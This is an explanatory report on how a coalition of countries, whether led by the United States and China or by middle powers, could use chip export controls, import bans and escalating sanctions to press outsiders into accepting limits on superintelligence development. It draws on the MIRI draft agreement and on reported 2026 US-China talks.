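# How a coalition of countries can pressure outsiders to adopt safety restrictions on AI development

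## The problem of the country that does not join

Safety restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are binding limits on how companies and governments develop it. A restriction may cap the size of a training run, require tests before a developer releases a model, or ban certain lines of research. Supporters of international limits worry that AI systems will escape human control, or that criminals and hostile states will use them to get new weapons, before anyone knows how to prevent it. Many worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

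*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers want the United States and China to lead, but neither government is close to signing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. President Trump rejected the idea because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). A month later, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing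 to slow down.

Countries that accept common restrictions and act together towards the rest form a coalition. A country that has not accepted the restrictions is an outsider, or a "non-party" if they take the form of a treaty. Outsiders matter because the worst dangers of AI would spread beyond the country that created them. If ASI is as dangerous as the MIRI researchers believe, one careless project in any country would defeat the precautions taken everywhere else.

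### What an outsider gains by staying out

A country free rides when it benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. When a coalition pauses AI development, the risk of a catastrophe falls for every country, including those that did not pause. An outsider gives up nothing, and its companies may gain the customers that the members' companies lose. If every government reasons this way, each waits for the others and no coalition forms.

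Outsiders also burden the members. In a post on non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft agreement, points out that members have to monitor outsiders, and that this burden is heaviest in the early days, when there are many states to monitor and few members to share the work. Small countries with little intelligence capacity then have good reason to delay joining. Members may also suspect one another of secretly moving forbidden research to a country that inspectors cannot enter.

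*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rational government might not want to free ride on others' restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather that both held back, and races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think ASI presents a trust dilemma, because a state that races for it risks war with its rivals, loss of control over the system it builds, and an extreme concentration of power at home. If they are right, proof that the others have stopped will do more to persuade an outsider than punishment will. But they say their argument applies only to governments that understand what ASI could do and put survival first. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see its competitors' restraint as a chance to get ahead. Trump's comment that "whoever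 wins AI wins", which Kumari quotes, suggests that he does not see AI as a trust dilemma.

Researchers can move to an outsider too. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, so a few departures could matter a good deal. So far the flow has favoured the United States. According to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Qian attributes this to better pay, more computing power and the excitement of working at the frontier. A strict halt would take away the last two, so the figure is weak evidence of where researchers would go if their own country banned their work.

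Companies that bear the cost of safety rules can lose business to companies that do not, and the MIRI team expects those losing business to lobby their governments against joining. Customers already switch readily to cheaper models. Polsia, a San Francisco startup that automates office work, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its tasks to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to El Financiero. That price gap arose without any coalition, and rules that raised members' costs would widen it.

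An outsider with few chips can still do research that makes each chip go further. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²², after four years, close to the level below which their draft requires no monitoring. But that trend comes from a world in which well-equipped laboratories were all working at full speed, and they think an outsider short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

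### How long a partial halt would last

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They added that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from ASI, so a developer that caught up would not necessarily be close to building it.

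Later measurements mostly support the six-month figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The Decoder reports that a British institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, which anyone can download, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

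Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came to a very different conclusion in July, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Those tests covered only one skill, and by November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated the gap at up to nine months, after the United States restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies and American developers made their models harder to copy.

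The "couple of years" is a rougher judgement. It depends heavily on whether third countries could keep buying chips in the meantime, which the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

A seven-month American lead may allow a slowdown of more than seven months, because Chinese developers move faster partly by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data a few months later for a fraction of the original price, and adopt methods that American firms have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", as in cycling, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. The estimate builds on work by the think tank IFP, which calculated that the top American laboratories' advantage in computing power, roughly 16 to 1, should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that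 distillation cuts that lead in half. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce.

If the follower gains that much from drafting behind the leader, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and the United States could restrain its own companies without an agreement and still keep its lead. Parrack (2026) is similarly unworried in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. By a different estimate, which gives the United States nine times China's computing power, American laboratories could match Chinese research with a fraction of their chips. But both arguments are about a slowdown, not a halt. After a halt, the follower could keep learning from the leader's last models, so it would probably catch up at about its present speed and only then have to advance on its own. For the complete halt that Scher and colleagues propose, six months or a little more still seems a fair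 guess at how long catching up would take.

In Washington, the short American lead over China has become an argument against any restraint. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Amodei does want to slow down, but in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

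### Clubs, and what a coalition can put behind the gate

A pause in AI development would make even the countries that do not join it safer, just as a lighthouse guides ships whose owners have not paid for it. A club is a group whose members accept burdens in return for benefits that non-members do not get. A coalition could form a club for AI by tying participation in the pause to other goods that it can withhold from outsiders. Countries that stayed out would lose access to those goods, and economists have a formal theory of how large that loss must be before joining becomes the better choice.

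A coalition could withhold a good many things:

- AI chips, through export controls, which are legal requirements to obtain permission before sending specified goods, software or knowledge abroad.
- The machines that make chips. Without them an outsider cannot easily replace the chips it is refused.
- Cloud access, because a company can rent over a network what it may not buy. When the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such renting in 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly pushed back its releases, according to Tom's Hardware.
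- Models. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic had stopped serving not only users in China but also companies anywhere in the world under majority Chinese ownership.
- Markets. The MIRI team suggests import bans on AI services from outsiders, which would also protect the members' companies from being undercut.
- Minerals and other raw materials for the AI supply chain.
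- Expertise. The MIRI draft would make it unlawful for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world.

The coalition would offer fewer rewards for joining than penalties for staying out. Members could use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit of joining. The MIRI team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly to make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

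### The chip supply chain

Most proposals use chips as leverage because a handful of companies control several steps in making them. These steps are chokepoints, meaning that each has so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

The AI chip supply chain begins with design. Epoch AI lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the largest designers, and their chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems). Huawei is Chinese and the other four are American.

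Chip fabrication is even more concentrated. The MIRI team notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants. Printing small enough transistors requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to it and feed it data quickly. According to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung earned 50 percent and 33 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron earned 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding).

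The MIRI team wrote its account of TSMC and ASML after publishing the draft in 2025, and China has been working on every step since. Recent figures show the clearest movement in memory. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm CXMT took 9 percent of world revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year before. HBM is harder to make, and no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although CXMT has reportedly begun early production runs and Huawei ships its own HBM without saying who makes it. CXMT also has no EUV machines, so the lithography chokepoint restricts Chinese memory as well as Chinese processors.

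Who joins the coalition therefore changes what it can do. The MIRI team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips it already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Without China, the coalition would face a country that designs its own AI chips and is learning to make the memory they need. There is evidence on how much recent controls have slowed China, but the answer is disputed.

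### Denial and inducement

Withholding can serve two aims, denial and inducement. Denial means withholding resources to slow an outsider down, whatever policy it adopts. For example, the United States bars SK hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory to China, and China could not lift that ban by passing a strict AI safety law. Inducement means tying penalties and rewards to the outsider's policy so that it chooses to join. The MIRI team's import ban on AI services works this way, because a country escapes it by accepting the restrictions.

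A coalition can use a chip ban to pressure an outsider to join, if it would lift the ban when the outsider signs, or simply to limit the outsider's AI development. These aims can conflict. An outsider that expects to stay cut off regardless gains nothing by changing its policy and has a strong reason to build its own supply. DeepSeek is already moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. A coalition that promises chips in exchange for membership must be ready to supply them, which is uncomfortable when it cannot fully check a rival's compliance.

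Experts disagree about who should put pressure on outsiders. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead together, because they expect the two could bring in nearly every other state. Others would start with the middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China, and have them press both. Anthropic argues that democracies should keep their lead in compute over China, and Amodei backs limits on the chips, chipmaking equipment and models that China can obtain, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Opponents of exclusion object to the whole approach. Among them is the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The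 four positions differ on whether any penalty could outweigh what a government hopes to gain from AI, whether members would stay united once the penalties cost them money, how much losing access to chips slows a determined country, and how much of an outsider's work others could see.

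## A coalition led by the United States and China

Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the dangerous work from the start. Scher and colleagues base their draft agreement on this. They expect a joint halt to last longer than a halt by the United States alone, but still to fail eventually unless the rest of the world followed.

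Together, the United States and China would have a good deal of leverage over other countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both of them. A country under pressure from one can often turn to the other, but not if both make the same demand. China would also bring its own chip industry into the coalition, leaving outsiders with almost nowhere else to buy chips. It also has partners that the United States might struggle to recruit. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

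Scher and colleagues' claim that these two members would be enough assumes a "very ASI-concerned" coalition, whose leaders believe that ASI could cause human extinction and will give up a great deal to prevent it. If the two governments signed mainly to calm a trade dispute, they would have the same tools but much less reason to use them against a friendly country that stayed out.

The draft puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which can admit other states later and can act only by consensus. Each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. But the council must approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, so either country could block an inspection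 on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages both countries to keep using.

Taiwan is an especially difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

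### What the members accept

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would immediately restrict developers. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that level by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount of compute. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft also caps further training of old models at 10²³ FLOP, so developers could not use it to get around the ban. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

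Members would also have 120 days to move their larger clusters of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could watch what the chips do. Outside those sites, nobody could run a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as the draft's unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the limits on training. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore run experiments, but would need a long time to complete a banned run.

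Members would also ban the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or trainable with less computing power. Without these bans, better methods would gradually make the limits on computing power useless.

### A country that refuses

Suppose a country owns 5,000 H100s, makes no chips of its own and refuses to sign. If its chips worked together as efficiently as the 16 in the calculation above, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days (730 × 16 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 2.3). A run a hundred times larger would take nearly eight months. The country could therefore break the coalition's main limit in its first week outside the coalition, but it would struggle to match the largest developers.

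The coalition's members would begin by refusing, by default, to sell the country AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including smartphone processors. These controls would take effect slowly, because the country would keep the 5,000 chips it already had, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip remains useful for a few years. During those years the coalition would depend on its other measures.

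The country could still rent computing power from members, because inspectors would see how it used the members' chips. Scher and colleagues propose banning these rentals and cutting off access to members' models only if the coalition needs to apply more pressure.

Under import bans, the country's AI companies would lose their customers in the United States, China and every other member state. How much pressure this created would depend on why the country wanted AI. It would put less pressure on a government that mainly builds systems for its army or intelligence services, because that government has few customers in those countries.

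The country would also find it harder to get help from abroad. Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from assisting banned research, even when the work spans several countries. Scher and colleagues at MIRI give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each member state involved would be responsible for stopping its part. They add that researchers who moved to an outsider to do banned work should know that they risk arrest. If the government still didn't change its mind, members could turn to visa bans and broader economic sanctions.

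Article XII of the draft provides for "protective actions" against any country, member or not, that is credibly moving towards ASI. The MIRI team describes these actions as escalating from sanctions to cyberattacks on the ASI project, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the project, regardless of whether international law permits it.

A country could easily trigger these actions. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create ASI, so the two-day run might be enough. Its first article also gives only members the right to own AI chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. On that reading, 5,000 unmonitored chips would give members cause for complaint before the country had trained anything. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not obstruct them,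 but each could decide whether to help look for dangerous projects in outside countries.

The country would have much to gain by signing:

| | If the country stays out | If it joins |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Members refuse to sell by default | Members sell by default and track each chip |
| Chipmaking equipment | Members refuse to sell by default | The United States and China must both agree to each sale |
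| The chips it already owns | Members may disable them if it moves towards ASI | It keeps them, under inspection |
| AI services | Members ban imports | It can sell to members |
| Computing power abroad | It can rent under supervision, unless members tighten the rules | It can use the coalition's clusters for approved purposes |
| Former AI developers | Members' citizens may not help them with banned research | The coalition pays for them to move into safer work |

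Most of these penalties are inducements, because the country could end them by signing. But a country could avoid protective actions without joining, as long as it did not move towards ASI. The coalition would thus use force only to stop dangerous projects, and would rely on trade and technology to win members.

The offer is weaker because developers have already released many capable models for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now prevent people from using them. A country with 5,000 chips could run those models without asking the coalition for anything. It would miss out on the better chips and the access to members' markets, but these matter more to a country with a large AI industry than to one that only wants to use AI.

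### The rules on leaving

A country might join, buy chips and equipment as a member, and then leave to build ASI. The draft has two safeguards against this. First, it restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, even between members, because a chip is out of date in a few years while a factory can keep producing. Second, under Article XV, a country that wants to leave must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and any other assets that could help it build ASI. Members could still take protective actions against it afterwards.

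These rules would make membership safer for the other members but make joining riskier. The imagined country could refuse to sign and keep its 5,000 chips, at least until it did something dangerous. If it signed and later withdrew, it would have to stop using the chips. A cautious government might prefer to wait to see whether the coalition lasted.

The withdrawal rule would also be much easier to enforce against a small country than against the United States or China. If the United States withdrew, probably only China could make it neutralise its data centres, and China would be confronting a nuclear power.

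### Conceded weaknesses

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has drawbacks. The world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and control data centres. They still think a race to ASI would be more dangerous and would probably concentrate power in even fewer hands.

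The MIRI team expects covert projects inside the coalition to be as much of a threat as outsiders. The team also describes a case that could be worse, in which a country openly races to build artificial superintelligence because it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other governments would probably try sabotage first. But if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and start racing too. The agreement's stability therefore depends on members believing that they can stop a holdout, even if they never have to.

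Nuclear weapons are the precedent that both documents cite most, but that precedent includes failures. The MIRI team gives North Korea as an example of how countries can respond to a holdout. It suffered severe sanctions after leaving the NPT, but still built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them outside the treaty, and insist that even one ASI would be too many. The draft therefore includes protective actions as well as sanctions, and requires members to do more than refrain from helping holdouts.

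To keep AI researchers from moving to outside countries, the MIRI team proposes using both threats and money. Members would track former AI researchers, interview them and pay them to do safer work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to progress at the frontier. Governments could keep track of that many people and pay them well. They did something similar from 1994, when the International Science and Technology Center began giving former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. But such a scheme would do little about researchers who already live in an outside country and want to stay there.

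The burden of monitoring outsiders is easier to deal with, because the United States and China would do much of the expensive early work and the members of the Executive Council would pay the coalition's regular budget. A small country could join later without paying to build its own intelligence service, though this gives it another reason to wait.

The hardest problem is a lack of political will, which Scher and colleagues do not claim to have solved. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be unacceptable, but they offer little evidence that leaders will come to see it that way. In the meantime, they propose starting with openness and measures to build trust, and imposing the full set of limits only later.

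### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the results of their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September included agreements to communicate better about AI risks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for the autumn as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

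The most concrete result came in September, when the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a separate dialogue on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) to refer to AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two sides had agreed to discuss ASI.

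An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and it resembles the trust-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with. But it would not limit anyone's training runs or give the two countries a common policy towards a third. Trump also did not see it as a step towards a slowdown, and CBS News quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more, and said he did not want the two countries to open up their AI work to each other. The MIRI draft would require him to give up that lead and admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

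The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November went a little further, though it is unclear how far. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention any agreed restrictions. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump opposed regulating AI globally.

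Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The idea fits his rejection of global rules, because an arrangement between two governments needs no world regulator, and it resembles the MIRI draft only in that respect.

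Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, where he described an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. He said this would not affect the two countries' competition over AI. Such a rule could matter a great deal in a war, but it would not limit the size of the models a company could train. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so the American account comes from what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

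Both countries already restrict exports that matter for AI, but they target each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, CNA reports. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Under the MIRI draft, each government would instead sell the other AI chips by default and join it in refusing them to outsiders, which would take more trust than either has shown.

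The progress so far also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, according to CNA, Trump assured Xi that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office, whereas a halt of the kind that Scher and colleagues want might have to last for decades. His party also lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research interviewed by CNA, thinks the defeat has left him less able to deliver what he promises. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

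## A coalition of middle powers that pressures the two leaders

Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted limits on AI development, so a coalition that waits for both may never begin. Some AI safety groups want the middle powers to start one instead. These countries have a lot at stake but little control over the technology. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and American and Chinese developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models. Nearly everyone else uses their models over the internet.

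Some middle-power leaders already want to act together, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney complained that great powers use trade and supply chains as leverage over weaker states. He warned that middle powers will be "part of the menu" unless they bargain as a group (quoted in Toda Peace Institute, *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted*, 2026).

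### What Conjecture and ControlAI propose

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have designed an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. They expect that once AI does most AI research, the leading country will improve its AI fastest and its lead will keep growing. Eventually it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning no other state could resist it. Before that point, humans might lose control of the AI, or a rival might attack while it still could.

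In earlier conflicts, a middle power could ally with one superpower and hope that it won. Conjecture and ControlAI call this strategy "Vassal's Wager". They think it would fail in a race to ASI even if the chosen superpower won, because a country with ASI could break any promise to its allies.

Their agreement would rely on a separate verification scheme, such as Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, and would pressure other countries in four ways to adopt it.

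Members would begin by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from non-members. The export controls could do real damage to non-members, because a coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold every new EUV machine and most high-bandwidth memory. The import restrictions would hurt members too. With both superpowers outside the coalition, a complete ban would cut members off from all fifty of those top-ranked models, and their companies would have to rely on domestic models or ones they had already downloaded.

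Penalties would then rise as an outsider's research became more dangerous. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then move to a broad embargo, and finally isolate the country economically. The agreement would define the red lines in advance and specify the response to crossing each one.

Every member would respond to a breach at the same time, which Conjecture and ControlAI call "escalation in unison". This would make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation, such as a ban on mineral exports, across the whole group. If the Netherlands alone stopped supplying American chip factories, the United States could concentrate on punishing the Netherlands.

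Few countries make commitments this firm, even to their allies. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, examined five defence arrangements in the Indo-Pacific and found that none obliges a partner to defend another militarily. Each contains only a promise to "act" after an armed attack, without specifying how. Conjecture and ControlAI want governments to promise specific and expensive measures, which many governments would be directing at their most important ally.

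The last part is a declaration by members that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This would let them claim a right to use force in self-defence in extreme cases.

The trade restrictions are inducements because an outsider could escape them by joining the coalition. It could avoid the heavier penalties without joining, as long as it did not cross the red lines. Using force would be the purest form of denial.

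### Why a superpower might switch from racing to joining

Suppose the coalition has formed and the United States and China are both still racing. Each has lost some customers and suppliers, but neither wants to stop while the other continues. If China then joined, the United States would face both the coalition's penalties and the loss of trade with China. It would also have less to fear from stopping, because inspectors could check that China had stopped. China would be in the same position if the United States joined first, so each superpower would have a reason not to be the last one outside. Conjecture and ControlAI think that this could turn the race into cooperation and that the remaining countries would probably follow. Economists model such cascades as tipping points.

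*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on ASI can serve a superpower's own interests when the harm from an uncontrolled ASI exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. By that reasoning, a coalition's penalties matter most to a government that is already close to undecided. If a government puts the benefit of winning at 100 and the danger at 95, a penalty of 10 would change its decision. If it puts the danger at only 20, the penalty has to exceed 80. Persuading leaders that ASI is dangerous would therefore reduce the penalty the coalition needs to impose.

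### The 20 percent thresholds

A small group that tried to isolate the United States would mainly hurt itself. Conjecture and ControlAI therefore recommend that the agreement take effect only once its signatories represent at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, countries could sign and see who else was willing without giving up much or antagonising a superpower.

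The rich democracies could meet the GDP threshold alone. In June 2026 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, proposed an alliance of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which he calls the D7. *After the Rupture* (Rasmussen 2026) puts their combined GDP at roughly $36 trillion, or around 30 percent of the world's. The group could lose almost a third of that GDP and still meet the threshold.

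The population requirement is much harder to meet. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so the coalition would need about 1.66 billion. The D7 has about 770 million: 450 million in the EU, 123 million in Japan, 70 million in the United Kingdom, 52 million in South Korea, 41 million in Canada, 28 million in Australia and 5 million in New Zealand. The coalition would need another 890 million people from other countries.

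| Possible coalition | People (millions, rounded) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The D7 | 770 | 9% |
| The D7, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 1,775 | 21% |
| The D7 and India | 2,240 | 27% |

India could close the gap alone. Without India, the coalition would need several very large countries, and the total would fall below 20 percent if any of the four in the table stayed out.

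These countries have less to withhold than Japan or Germany, because they make few of the machines and components that AI developers need. They might also see a ban on American and Chinese AI services as a ban on cheap technology they want, and China has been courting the Global South with AI partnerships. The D7 would probably have to offer them something substantial to join. The population threshold gives the coalition a better claim to speak for the world, but it also gives India, or a few other large countries, a near-veto over whether the coalition begins.

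### Would it work?

Leaders who expect ASI within two to five years might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance. Conjecture and ControlAI largely agree, and they include the right of self-defence partly because they think even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believes ASI is within reach. They also hope sanctions would slow a superpower's AI programme long enough for members to prepare a military deterrent.

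Economic pressure works best if it starts early. AI chips stay useful for a few years, so an embargo that began two years before a country expected to build ASI would leave it with most of the computing power it already had. The embargo could still stop the country from expanding. But governments are least willing to accept the economic costs early on, while ASI seems distant.

Washington could also persuade members to leave one at a time. It could offer one government lower tariffs and threaten another with the loss of military protection, and the first to leave would get the best deal. The proposal's first version did not address this. Its proponents have since suggested heavy penalties for members that defect, but they ultimately rely on the argument that a bribe would not tempt leaders who believe that even the best outcome of an American ASI is the end of their country's independence.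 This may be true of a few leaders, but it is harder to believe of 20 or 30 governments through several elections. Nagy and Ping (2025), in *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers*, are pessimistic about such coalitions in general.

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues against this approach. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but calls their plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that greatly rewards defection. He sees no way a US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because rejecting foreign demands is popular at home, AI is too strategically important, and even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American companies.

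Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which the EU has delayed enforcing several times. He expects that whenever a rule becomes a real burden, American developers will ask their government for help and get it. He thinks the EU's data protection law succeeded partly because few senior politicians paid attention to such rules at the time, whereas AI is now far too prominent to escape their notice. He adds that attempts to constrain the United States from abroad make Americans think of AI safety as a foreign cause, and make middle-power governments suspect that their advisers care more about the world than about their own country. He would rather those advisers worked on defending against criminals who use AI and on protecting national economies.

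This is good evidence about how the United States responds to weak pressure, but it shows little about how it would respond to an embargo. Neither the AI Act nor the appeals at the United Nations that Leicht discusses threatened one. Leicht says that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but that using it would be economically suicidal. His argument therefore better supports the prediction that the members would never go through with the plan than the claim that the plan would fail if they did. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump did say he wanted joint guardrails with Xi, but he may be willing to bargain with China and still refuse demands from a middle power such as Canada.

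### Trading support for access

Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also fears that middle powers will be at the mercy of a country with superintelligence, but he gives almost the opposite advice. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence first, and that the United States could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. He argues that middle powers should help the United States beat China and demand continued access to its best AI in return. Under his proposal, their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

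Davidson suggests several ways middle powers could make it harmful for the United States to break the deal. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, adopt AI widely so that American companies depended on their business, and buy large stakes in those companies. They would also need a credible alternative to the United States, and Davidson sees only China. If the United States cut them off, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what their politicians would consider today.

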